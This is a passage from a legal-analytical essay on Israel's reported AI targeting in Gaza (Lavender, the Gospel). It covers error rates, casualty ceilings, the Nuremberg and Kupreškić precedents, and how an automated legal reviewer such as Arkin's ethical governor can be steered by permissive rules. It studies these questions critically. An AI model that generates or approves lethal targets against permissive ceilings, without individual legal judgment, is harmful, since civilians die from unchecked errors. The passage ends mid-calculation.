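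Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage of an attack, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. Otherwise an army could meet the duty by carefully establishing that a factory is a lawful target, even if it then sent its pilots so high that they bombed a similar civilian factory by mistake.

The first stage is a question of law. If the army's definition of a Hamas operative includes police officers and civil defense workers, as B. said it sometimes did, even software that applies the definition without error will mark civilians as operatives.

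The later stages rely on what Wolf calls proxy features. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that membership. Hamas fighters often wear no uniform, so the software combines many weak signs. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 percent chance of belonging to the group, and someone who shows nine has a 75 or 80 percent chance. Wolf does not think the law forbids this. All identification in war is a matter of probability, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more mistakes than people.

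*Automating civilian harm* (2026), by the lawyer Taylor Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, concludes that Israel's use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the paper, Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning, in which the software starts with a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them.

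With this method, the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Andersin cites a 2021 assessment of that year's Gaza war, which similarly found that the IDF lacked data to teach a targeting system what is not a target. Such software can rank people by how much they resemble militants, but someone has to check a sample by hand to estimate how many of those above the threshold are civilians. The Israeli staff reportedly did so, which counts in the military's favor because Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution a military can take.

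### Why a 10 percent error rate does not settle the matter

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" to mean both the share of civilians who are wrongly marked as targets and the share of marked targets who are civilians. These rates can be very different. At its reported error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, about 0.16 percent of Gaza's civilians but 10 percent of the people on the list.

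Militants are a small minority of the population, so a small change in the share of civilians wrongly marked makes a large difference to the share of names on the list that are wrong. If the software marked 0.5 percent of civilians instead, and found the same number of militants, the list would contain about 11,300 wrong names, a quarter of the total. Andersin makes the same general point with a population of 200,000 and an error rate of 0.1 percent. That would produce 200 wrong identifications, although her article gives the figure as 2,000.

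The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. That rule applies to each person, while an error rate describes a whole list. If an officer knows that a marked man gave his phone to his brother last month, the officer has to doubt the identification, however high the score. Someone who barely passes the cut-off is also usually a more doubtful case than the average person on the list.

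The amount of doubt that makes an attack unlawful depends on which state's reading of the rule is correct. Britain's standard of "substantial doubt" might or might not cover a one in ten chance that the target is a civilian. Norway's reading also considers the consequences of not attacking, so the same evidence could be enough to justify attacking a man who seems to be aiming a rocket launcher but not a man asleep in bed.

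Andersin writes that a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 people "were unlawfully targeted," assuming that the army attacked everyone on the list. Even on that assumption, the claim goes too far, because an attacker who makes an honest mistake after taking all feasible precautions has not broken the rule. The military could also point out that people working without software make mistakes, but nobody has published a comparable error rate for Israeli analysts who work by hand.

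But under Wolf's test, even attacks with a low error rate are unlawful if the military could reduce the rate further without an unacceptable burden. Halving the errors spares one person in every ten marked if two targets in ten are wrong, but only one in 200 if one target in a hundred is wrong. At Lavender's reported rate, it would have taken about 1,850 wrong names off the list, so even a fairly burdensome check could have been feasible and therefore compulsory.

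### How much checking the law requires

Wolf says a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, such as extra time, extra staff or missed targets. Requiring a higher score, for example, protects civilians but lets more militants escape. In his illustration, 99 percent of people who show every sign are militants, but only half of all militants show every sign. A commander may take the missed militants into account. This test is generous to a military, but Wolf adds that an attack must meet the basic rules of distinction and proportionality however burdensome the precautions would be.

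The 20-second check that B. described looks weak even by this standard, though Andersin concedes that it is unclear how much time the law requires. A better check need not have taken many people. At ten minutes per name, 31 analysts working 40 hours a week could have reviewed all 37,000 people in five weeks. At an hour per name, 185 analysts could have done it in the same time. The military itself had expected review to take longer than seconds. In 2023 an Israeli official said that preparing a target now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review."

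B. said that on quiet days the army lowered the threshold because it had run out of targets. Analysts' heavy workload in October 2023 cannot explain this. On a quiet day they have more time to check each name, so the law requires more careful checking. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, similarly concludes that the evidence shows the military using its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

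The strongest defense of the threshold is that it was only the start of the process. The IDF says that an analyst must examine each target independently of the software. Andersin cites an account by Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan in which legal advisers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers review the targets. If these reviews always happened, the score was only a reason to examine someone more closely, and a low threshold would have wasted staff time without endangering civilians. The defense fails for any unit that treated Lavender's list as proof, and three officers told The New York Times that some units did.

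The use of software does not excuse the people who relied on it. An analysis of Lavender on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, rejects the idea of a "responsibility gap," in which nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. Someone chose the threshold and someone else approved the strike, and the duty to verify applies to anyone who plans or decides on an attack.

### Bombing people at home

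Wolf observes that choosing the family home as the place of attack appears to maximize civilian harm, when the law requires feasible steps to minimize it. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an article on the use of numbers in military decisions, describes these precautions as obligations that a military must exhaust before and during a proportionality assessment. If the staff expect ten civilian deaths at a man's home and none on the road he takes each morning, they must first consider waiting for him on the road, even though ten is below the ceiling.

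If an attack is aimed at a fighter, the law treats the deaths of his relatives as incidental harm, so the relatives do not have to be lawful targets themselves. Andersin misstates this rule when objecting that the army bombed families without verifying that each member was taking part in the fighting. The stronger objection is that the army may have been able to kill the fighter without killing his relatives.

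The IDF rejects the officers' account, so it has not defended a preference for homes. Deptula comes closest to defending one in print. He argues that the law lets a commander strike even when civilians are nearly certain to die, because otherwise fighters would surround themselves with civilians to gain immunity. He is right, and a Hamas fighter does not become immune by going home to his children. But the argument justifies a strike on a home only when the army has no reasonable chance to attack the fighter elsewhere.

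Attacking men at home also has a practical defense, which is that a house stays in one place. The American strikes on Iraqi leaders relied partly on satellite phones that, according to Human Rights Watch, gave a position only to within 100 meters, an area of more than 31,000 square meters. If Israeli tracking was similarly imprecise, a bomb aimed at a man's phone in a crowded street could have missed him and killed strangers. Some fighters may also have gone straight from their homes into tunnels, in which case home may have been the only place to attack them.

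These reasons apply only to some targets, so staff would have had to consider them for each strike. The Lavender report instead describes officers bombing homes "without hesitation, as a first option." One source explained that homes were easier to find, but the law requires feasible precautions even when they are inconvenient.

Suppose that, in A.'s example of a house with one militant and ten other people, waiting for the militant to leave would spare the others but give him an even chance of escaping. It is hard to see how the risk of letting one junior fighter escape could outweigh sparing ten people, unless he was about to do something unusually dangerous.

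The timing of a strike also affects how many civilians it endangers. Human Rights Watch credited the Americans and British with bombing at night in Iraq, when fewer civilians were on the streets. But striking a family home at night endangers more civilians, because everyone is likely to be inside.

The lack of warnings is easier to defend. The treaty requires a warning only where circumstances permit, and a target who is warned will leave. The use of unguided bombs is harder to judge. The law does not generally require precision weapons, and a military may save scarce ones for a more dangerous enemy. But if a small guided bomb could have destroyed one room instead of the whole house, officers had to consider using it for that strike, and a rule that based the choice of weapon on the target's rank discouraged them from doing so.

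### How far experts agree

Lawyers and soldiers may agree on all of this and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive. Daniel Statman and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection*, a 2020 experiment published in the European Journal of International Law. According to Andersin, they asked legal experts from 11 countries, military officers and laypeople to judge proportionality, and the academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life.

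In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal already expected commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories to reach different conclusions. The law protects civilians largely by relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander," so that protection is uneven if reasonable people differ widely.

Experts who disagree about how many civilian deaths a target can justify can still agree about many strikes. If three experts set the limit for a target at 3, 10 and 25 civilian deaths, all of them would accept a strike expected to kill 2 civilians and reject one expected to kill 50. They would disagree about a strike expected to kill 20. One expert's opinion that such a strike was excessive is therefore weak evidence that it was unlawful.

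The experiment is also a reason not to treat a ceiling as a permission. If experts cannot agree on a number when they know what the target is, a headquarters has little basis for choosing one number for thousands of unidentified targets. Even if officers agreed on a number, that would not prove it was lawful. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock says that terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" leave commanders discretion and that practice shapes the law. Officers who have worked under a ceiling of 20 for months may come to think of 20 as normal.

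Some of the reported practices look clearly unlawful, whatever the right limit on civilian deaths is. An officer may not use a ceiling on those deaths instead of weighing the individual strike, and an army may not define civil defense workers as fighters. It may not check only that a target is male when it has time for a better check. It also may not attack a man at home as the first option without considering whether it could attack him elsewhere.

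The legality of a ceiling of 20 civilian deaths is contested if officers really did weigh every strike below it, although killing a junior militant could rarely justify a number close to that. The legality of a 10 percent error rate is also contested, because it depends on what further checks were feasible and how much doubt the law tolerates. The largest strikes are the hardest to judge, because killing a battalion or brigade commander during a ground war can have very high military value. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether it justified more than 100 expected civilian deaths.

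## Legal analysis of unlawful rules applied strike by strike

Whether every strike under an unlawful standing rule is also unlawful depends on what is wrong with the rule. An order to kill prisoners is illegal on its face because nobody can lawfully carry it out. A civilian-harm ceiling that officers treat as a permission is illegal because it removes a judgment the law requires, but some of the strikes under it would have been lawful anyway. In other cases, officers weigh every strike and can defend each decision, yet the total number of civilian deaths looks impossible to justify.

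The reporting on Gaza raises all three problems. Counting civil defense workers as fighters would be illegal on its face. Treating a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike as permission removes the proportionality judgment that the law requires for each strike. If the IDF is right that commanders weighed each strike, its critics' case would rest mainly on the total civilian harm across all strikes.

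### Orders that are criminal on their face

From December 1947 to October 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and thirteen other senior German officers in the High Command case. Much of the evidence concerned orders from Hitler's headquarters that the defendants had passed down to their troops. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reprints long extracts from the judgment. The tribunal held that a field commander was guilty for passing on an order only if it was "criminal upon its face" or he knew it was criminal. Otherwise he could presume that someone had settled its legality before issuing it. The judges did not expect him to draw fine distinctions on disputed questions of law.

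One of the orders in the case was the Commando Order of October 1942, in which Hitler told his forces to kill captured enemy commandos, even those in uniform. According to *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), from the same Commission, Hans Reinhardt's panzer army received the order and Reinhardt passed it down. Hans von Salmuth's headquarters sent it on with a covering letter, which he said his chief of staff had no authority to sign. The tribunal convicted both men of war crimes, on evidence that went well beyond this order, and sentenced Reinhardt to 15 years and von Salmuth to 20.

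The Commando Order was a standing rule, since it governed future captures. But a soldier guarding a single commando could tell that the order was illegal from the fact that the man had surrendered, without knowing how many other prisoners there were.

The tribunal also held the people who write such rules responsible. It ruled that a staff officer who turns a criminal idea into a properly drafted order commits a crime, even though he commands nobody. Rudolf Lehmann, who headed the armed forces' legal department, was sentenced to seven years in prison.

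Someone who sees only one strike can usually recognize a rule like this as manifestly unlawful, provided the strike file still contains the fact that makes it so. A reviewer who reads that the target is a civil defense worker can object at once. But if an analyst has already applied the rule and entered the man as a "Hamas operative," the file no longer shows that he is a civil defense worker. A soldier guarding a captured commando, by contrast, could see for himself that the man was a prisoner.

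An officer who knows that an order is criminal cannot stand by while his subordinates carry it out. The judges accepted that for a German general, countermanding Hitler would have been futile and resigning could have been dangerous, but they held that doing nothing did not free him of responsibility.

### Rules that remove a required judgment

Von Leeb was convicted over a different order, the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order of May 1941, which took offenses by Soviet civilians away from the military courts and let an officer decide on the spot whether to have a suspect shot. *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949), another part of the Commission's report, records that the tribunal found him guilty of transmitting and applying the order. He received three years, the lightest sentence, partly because prosecutors had produced no criminal order with his signature.

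The Barbarossa order also removed a judgment, the trial. A trial is part of what makes an execution lawful, so shooting a suspect without one is unlawful even if he was guilty. But a strike may satisfy proportionality even if nobody weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and so may still be lawful. This makes a casualty ceiling used as permission harder to recognize as illegal than the Barbarossa order.

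A closer parallel is the German practice of using prisoners of war to build fortifications. The older Hague Convention banned any work connected with the operations of war, while the later Geneva Convention banned only work with a direct connection. Its negotiators had considered explicitly banning fortification work but did not adopt the ban. Because the law was uncertain, the tribunal found that orders to use prisoners this way were not criminal on their face, as long as they did not involve dangerous areas. But it regarded making prisoners build field fortifications in a combat area as dangerous work, which was illegal.

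So a general instruction could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and a commander had to notice the difference. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves a plainly excessive strike could not defend himself by saying it was below the ceiling. But an officer who merely passed the ceiling on to his staff would have a good defense. Even experts disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive, so whether a ceiling is lawful on its own is the kind of disputed question the tribunal did not expect field commanders to resolve.

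The judgment also protects high commanders. In the tribunal's view, they cannot follow every detail of a modern war and may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out their tasks legally. A general who set a ceiling of 20 could therefore assume that his officers would weigh each strike, while the officers could assume that lawyers had checked the ceiling. Both might be acting honestly and could cite the High Command case, even though nobody had compared the expected deaths with the military advantage.

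The officer loses his presumption if he has specific knowledge that the order is illegal. The general loses his if he neglects the supervision of his subordinates so badly that he in effect accepts their crimes. If reports reached headquarters that strike cells were treating 20 as a permission, the general could no longer rely on their judgment. The presumptions also concern only personal guilt, so the state still has to answer for unlawful strikes even if no court could convict anyone.

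Someone who sees only one strike will usually not find this kind of illegality manifest. If the staff expect 18 civilian deaths and the target is a man who guards a storeroom, a reviewer may well conclude that the strike is excessive, but cannot tell whether the rule or one officer's bad judgment led to it. If the staff expect two deaths and the target is a rocket crew, nothing will look wrong. The file might contain no reasons for the decision, but that could also happen if an officer weighed the strike carefully and wrote nothing down.

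### The Kupreškić judgment and its critics

The best-known judicial statement that attacks that look lawful individually can be unlawful together comes from a January 2000 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The tribunal convicted five men over the April 1993 massacre in the Bosnian village of Ahmići. The defense had argued that the village was a legitimate target because a few residents had taken up arms. The judges rejected this argument and also discussed civilian deaths in attacks on military targets more generally.

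In *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), the ICTY judges observed in paragraphs 524 to 526 that the rules on precautions are loosely worded and leave attackers a lot of discretion. To narrow that discretion, they turned to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where treaties are silent. They gave the example of repeated attacks, all or most of which might fall in a "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness." They thought it "might be warranted" to conclude that the cumulative effect of such attacks was unlawful, because the pattern could endanger civilians excessively.

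This argument has little weight as precedent. The case did not involve a series of bombardments, so the judges didn't need it to reach their verdict, and they put it tentatively. They also held that the tribunal's decisions do not bind later courts as precedents do in England or the United States.

Later that year, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal called the passage a progressive statement of the law but criticized its practical meaning as unclear. The committee thought that attacks that are all lawful do not amount to a crime just because there are many of them. It took the judges to be calling for a comparison of all the civilian victims with the goals of the whole campaign.

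The committee is right about attacks that are known to be lawful, but the judges were writing about attacks that nobody could confidently classify. For those, the significance of a long series of strikes depends on whether the doubt is about the facts or the law. If an outsider does not know the facts, such as whether each officer checked that the family had left, a long series probably includes some unlawful strikes, even if nobody can say which. If the doubt is about the law, such as whether 15 civilian deaths are too many for one junior militant, repeating the strike does not help to resolve it, because the answer is the same for every strike with the same facts.

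The Kupreškić argument also leaves unclear who would be responsible. The officer who approves the three-hundredth strike may know nothing about the other 299. If the total made all of them unlawful, an approval that was lawful when an officer gave it could later become unlawful because of other people's decisions.

International criminal law does consider patterns for some crimes. The ICTY judges wrote that crimes against humanity normally consist of a course of conduct, and that the accused must know the wider context of his act. For persecution, one of these crimes, a court must not consider each act in isolation. But crimes against humanity require an attack directed against a civilian population, and a high civilian toll from strikes on fighters does not by itself prove such an attack. The Rome Statute treats any order to commit crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, but someone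 who sees only one strike lacks the context needed to recognize the crime.

The High Command tribunal faced this problem too when it judged German commanders who had handed prisoners of war over to the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. The SD could not account for these prisoners afterwards. The tribunal ruled that orders to hand them over were criminal, particularly because the circumstances and published orders must have led commanders to know or suspect that the SD would kill them. But it refused to presume that every commander knew about the mass murders by the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads, just because so many people had died. It required evidence of what each man knew, and when. A pattern can therefore make a routine act criminal, but only for people in a position to see the pattern.

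### The argument against a running total

Most lawyers, like the IDF, read the proportionality rule as applying to one attack at a time. Lubell and Cohen want the law to take totals across attacks into account, but in *Strategic Proportionality* (2020) they agree that the existing rule does not. They report that Israel defended its earlier operations in Gaza using this same reading.

This reading is practical because an officer can judge a strike using what he knows about the target and the people nearby, but he cannot control what hundreds of other officers do. Suppose the law set a maximum number of civilian deaths for a whole war, and the army had reached it. A strike on a rocket crew would then be illegal if it endangered one passerby, although the same strike would have been legal a week earlier. The crew would be just as dangerous, and the people it was firing at would lose protection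 because of strikes elsewhere.

"Proportionality" also has a separate meaning in the law on when states may go to war, where it limits the force used in self-defense. The Lieber Institute's *Parsing Proportionality* warns that lawyers make mistakes when they carry the concept from one body of law into another. A government may have used more force than self-defense required even if every strike was proportionate, and a strike can be disproportionate even in an entirely justified war.

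An officer must still use the information reasonably available to him, including the results of earlier strikes. If the last forty houses each held twice as many people as the software forecast, he should expect the next forecast to be too low. If killing hundreds of junior militants has not reduced the rocket fire, he should expect less military advantage from killing another. These results can make the next strike unlawful even if nobody totals the deaths across strikes. Someone who sees only one strike's file will miss this evidence, even though the single-attack reading of the law allows and sometimes requires its use.

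### Strategic proportionality and systemic collateral damage

The single-attack rule leaves some of the most important decisions in a war largely unregulated. Beer (2017) argues in *Military Strategy* that strategy affects the conduct of a war more than operational or tactical decisions do, and that it substantially shapes targeting policy. Yet the law of armed conflict does not directly address a military's choice of strategy. An army's decision to kill every member of an enemy organization instead of only its leaders will affect thousands of strikes, and the army makes it before anyone reviews those strikes individually.

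Lubell and Cohen, law professors in Britain and Israel, propose a new principle to fill a gap between two bodies of law. They point out that lawyers usually apply the law on going to war to the first decision to fight, and mainly in wars between states. The laws of war cover specific attacks. Every attack could therefore be proportionate while the total number of civilian casualties became intolerable.

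Under the proposed principle of strategic proportionality, the leaders on each side would have to assess throughout the war whether the overall harm outweighed their legitimate strategic aims. They would have to include harm that is hard to trace to any one attack, such as the psychological effects of months of bombing, or the cholera outbreak in Yemen that followed air strikes and blockades. Officers would still judge each attack under the existing rule. The principle would apply in every kind of armed conflict, regardless of who started it.

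Lubell and Cohen describe the principle as "at least" *lex ferenda*, or law as it ought to be. To show that states already act on something like it, they cite the American withdrawal from Vietnam in 1973 and the Israeli withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, both made without victory. These withdrawals are weak evidence of a legal rule, because both governments were losing soldiers and had strong political reasons to leave, whether or not they felt legally bound to end the war.

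The principle might also be less strict than it sounds. It would let leaders count benefits that the rule on single attacks leaves out, such as improving public morale and reducing the economic cost of living under rocket fire. A government that believes it is fighting for its survival, as Israeli commanders reportedly did in October 2023, could use those benefits to justify a very high death toll. And if experts can't agree on how many deaths one target justifies, they are unlikely to agree on how many a whole war justifies.

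The political scientist Neta Crawford focuses on the rules that produce the deaths rather than on the total. In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), a book about America's wars after 2001, she distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage," deaths that nobody intends but that an army can foresee from its rules of engagement, choice of weapons and usual tactics. The pilot may experience such a death as bad luck, but the institution knows that a certain number will happen under its rules, and it can change them. Crawford therefore holds the institution morally responsible as well as the individuals in it.

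The American experience with casualty cut-offs partly supports her view. But her theory concerns moral responsibility, and the law permits some foreseeable civilian deaths. The theory's practical advantage is that nobody has to decide how many deaths are too many for an entire war. If an army can see that one of its rules keeps causing deaths it could have avoided, it has a reason to change the rule, however many people have died so far.

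When the harm is excessive only in total, the problem will not be obvious to someone who sees one strike. The file will show a defensible decision, which is lawful on the prevailing reading of the law. Even a reviewer who knew the total would have trouble naming a rule that the individual strike broke.

### Ben Daniel's argument about separate approvals

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972 Magazine, 30 November 2026), Ben Daniel makes a more political version of the argument about totals. The essay opens with a cabinet discussion that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said that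 he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings.

A month later the army no longer had a shortage of targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. It produced targets very quickly and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. Under the laws of war, attacks are judged one at a time, so once an army has thousands of targets, he writes, judging each attack shows almost nothing about the overall result.

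If the cabinet story is accurate, it supports part of this. It would mean that the need for approved targets limited the bombing for at least a short time, even though the prime minister wanted more, so anything that increased the supply of targets removed a restraint. But the army's reported decisions to target junior militants and raise the limit on civilian harm would have made many more strikes possible even if analysts had kept choosing every target by hand, without software.

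Ben Daniel's argument also depends on what happened after the software suggested a target. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that the Gospel does not assess expected civilian harm, which staff do at later stages. If those staff had worked as carefully as before, faster suggestions would mostly have lengthened the queue. For the number of strikes to rise so sharply, the army must have added staff, made the later checks quicker or relied on targets it had already prepared.

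According to the insiders, checks on junior militants became much quicker and nobody weighed what each death would achieve. If so, the approvals were weak evidence of legality, even for a single strike, because nobody had made the required judgment. Careful review of each strike would have stopped some of them and lowered the total, so Ben Daniel goes too far when he suggests that examining attacks one at a time tells us almost nothing. His criticism applies much better to approvals that take seconds than to a review in which lawyers can refuse a strike. He is right, though, that even a careful approval does not show how many other strikes the army will carry out under the same rule.

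He adds that precision weapons can increase the total by making force easier to justify. As Israeli bombs became more accurate, he writes, they killed more people who were not the intended targets. The wars also differed in length and purpose, so greater accuracy may not have caused the increase. But an army that halves civilian deaths per strike and triples the number of strikes will still kill more civilians.

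Ben Daniel calls the war a genocide, an accusation that Israel rejects. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, and he finds that intent in public statements by the prime minister, the president and cabinet ministers. Those statements would not appear in a strike file, so a reviewer could correctly conclude that a strike on a rocket launcher was proportionate and have no way of knowing about them.

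### Margulies's benchmarks

In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Peter Margulies, an American law professor, thinks that existing law already requires states to look beyond the individual strike. He starts with avoidable deaths for which no individual planner has broken the law. In one example, a targeting team has only low-resolution video because the military has managed its supplies badly, and the team cannot fix the supply chain while planning an attack. If a reasonable commander would have relied on the video, the team has acted lawfully, although better equipment might have shown that civilians were there. In another example, an intelligence agency wrongly lists a man as a militant leader, and the commander in the field has no time to recheck the case.

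The second example closely resembles the situation of an officer who receives a name from Lavender. If the name is wrong, the officer may have acted reasonably on the information he had, but the people who chose the identification threshold could have prevented the mistake.

Margulies bases the state's duty on Article 57(1) of *Additional Protocol I*, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. He argues that "constant" means at every level and at all times, so the duty covers training, equipment and procedures as well as the choice of a target. The wording supports this reading, because "military operations" is broader than "attack." He acknowledges that most writers discuss constant care in relation to individual planners. He also describes the state's duty as one of good faith, a relaxed standard that varies with a state's resources, so a state could meet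 it and still have a poor record.

To give the duty more substance, he proposes benchmarks, which he presents as a suggestion for future law. A military would set goals for protecting civilians and try to preserve or restore its best past performance. He prefers to measure this mainly by good practices, with numbers as one possible indicator. He also borrows three procedures from American administrative law:

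- Before adopting a policy, officials would write a civilian impact statement that assesses its likely effects.
- They would have to give reasons for their choice.
- Other government bodies and outside organizations would be able to comment on it.

For the reported change of 7 October 2023, the benchmark could have been the earlier limit, which insiders remembered as zero civilian deaths for strikes on junior militants. An impact statement would have estimated how many people were likely to die if mid-ranking officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Commanders would then have had to explain why the military gain justified the change. Even if this was impossible in the first days, there was time in the following weeks, and again each time the number changed.

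The comment procedure is the least realistic part. No army is likely to show outside organizations a current casualty ceiling, because an enemy could use the number to work out how many civilians it needed nearby to make a strike harder to approve. Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists with security clearance could comment in secret, but they would be less independent. Officials could also write an impact statement to justify a decision they had already made.

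Someone would still have to collect the information and compare the forecasts with the deaths that follow. Otherwise, an impact statement would only add another forecast. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that Margulies cites, found that the US military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm over time.

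## What an AI reviewer could detect in a strike file

An AI that reviews strikes can use only the strike file, its instructions and any records its designers let it keep. The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show how much of a bad standing rule the AI could detect from these sources.

### How militaries use AI now

No military appears to have publicly confirmed using AI to check the legality of individual strikes, although one could be doing so in secret. According to *JUSTICE* (2026), a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the Israeli military uses its AI systems only to gather intelligence, and legal advisers later check the facts and legality of a proposed attack. *JUSTICE* reports that these advisers work in a "Target Room" with engineers and senior intelligence officers.

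The American system Maven also helps to plan attacks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that in the war with Iran, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a method of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), said militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

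Outsiders know little about how well these systems work. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes militaries for using them without transparent testing. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how much the public still does not know, including which decisions the military has automated. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what legislators should ask about protections against civilian harm. The Cove, an army website, reports that the Australian military is still reviewing the doctrine that would turn its AI policy into a working standard for commanders.

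### The strike file

In the example, an officer proposes to bomb the home of a junior militant. The file has seven fields.

| Field | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Junior militant | What he does, and how the military defines a militant |
| Identification score | 0.9 probability that he is a militant | Whether anyone has tested that figure |
| Chance that he is present | 0.7 | How old the location data are |
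| Collateral damage estimate | 15 civilian deaths | Whether a person counted the residents or a program estimated them |
| Weapon | A bomb that destroys the whole house | Whether a smaller one was available |
| Alternatives | None listed | Whether planners looked for any |
| Rule in force | Up to 20 expected civilian deaths | Whether the officer must still weigh the strike |

The example assumes, in the scoring system's favor, that the identification score is a probability. A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90 percent chance that the person is a militant only if tests show that nine in ten people with that score are militants.

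The staff who propose the strike also supply most of these entries. An Articles of War article describes a similar problem in the American review of new weapons, where the office that wants the weapon approved writes the description that the lawyers base their legal opinion on.

### The rule-checking reviewer

A rule-checking reviewer checks only whether a strike complies with the standing rules it was given. The strike passes because the 15 expected deaths are below the ceiling of 20 and the probability of 0.9 is above an identification threshold of, say, 0.8. If headquarters lowers the ceiling to 5 the next morning, the same strike fails, although the facts of the strike and the law have not changed. Because the verdict depends on the rule, it doesn't show whether the strike is lawful.

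This reviewer can approve unlawful strikes and reject lawful ones. With a ceiling of five expected civilian deaths, it would approve a strike expected to kill four civilians even if killing the target would achieve nothing. It would also reject a strike expected to kill six civilians if the target was a rocket crew about to fire on a town, though that strike could well be lawful.

The reviewer would still catch officers who exceeded their authority, and fatigue would not affect it during a night of heavy bombing. If the rules required officers to record why the military advantage justified the expected deaths, it could return any file with that field blank. But it would have no basis for rejecting a bad reason, and officers could paste the same sentence into every file.

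### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. It is the best-known early attempt to automate legal checks on the use of force. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally regard it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor sat between the software that proposed to fire and the weapon. It turned information about the scene into logical statements, such as "the target is near a hospital," and tested them against coded prohibitions and obligations.

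The governor ranked the laws of war above the rules of engagement. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), a companion report, explains that the laws of war define which lethal actions are absolutely forbidden, while the rules of engagement for a mission define which ones are obligatory. The drone could fire only if a rule of engagement required it to and no prohibition applied. Rules of engagement could add prohibitions, but they could not cancel one that came from the law. In one simulation, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The rules of engagement obliged the drone to attack them, but the governor blocked the attack because the legal protection of cultural property took priority. The report's answer to whether a robot should refuse an unethical order is "an unequivocal yes."

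Arkin's governor was therefore designed to apply the law, but its treatment of proportionality left a gap. A program can check whether a cemetery is near the target with a yes or no, but excessive harm is a matter of degree. In the prototype, someone rated a target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table set how much collateral damage each rating allowed: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical. In their demonstration, a single rating of 2 covered the small groups of enemy troops in the mission area.

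If a headquarters rated every junior militant 5, the governor would permit high collateral damage for each of them. No prohibition would block those strikes, because the governor used the table to determine what was proportionate. A permissive civilian-harm ceiling could enter the system in the same way, even though the designers had ranked the law above the military's own rules.

Arkin and colleagues recognized part of this danger, writing that the people who formulate rules of engagement and translate them into code would bear "great responsibility." They also considered letting two people with separate codes override a prohibition, and having the system report any override to military lawyers and international authorities. But an officer working with a permissive table would never need the override, so the lawyers would not receive a report.

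*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, assumes that the rules of engagement are lawful. It states that they "are required to be fully compliant with the laws of war." Militaries do have this duty, but a reviewer that assumes they have met it cannot discover a breach. The paper also proposes a numerical score for legal compliance, in which 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal and 1 means that it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it. If that lawyer has already accepted a ceiling of 20, the score will reflect the same opinion.

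The governor also depended on the drone being able to reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questions how anyone could guarantee this when fighters wear no uniform, since the machine must classify people before applying any rule to them.

### The law-applying reviewer

A law-applying reviewer judges each strike against the laws of war, whatever the standing rules allow. It can start by estimating how many civilians would die for each militant killed. The man in the example has a 0.9 probability of being a militant and a 0.7 probability of being at home. If the two are independent and the bomb is certain to kill him if he is there, the strike has a 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 chance of killing a militant. Dividing the 15 expected civilian deaths by 0.63 gives about 24 civilian deaths for each militant killed. Including the chance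 that the strike kills the man and he is a civilian adds only 0.07 to the 15.

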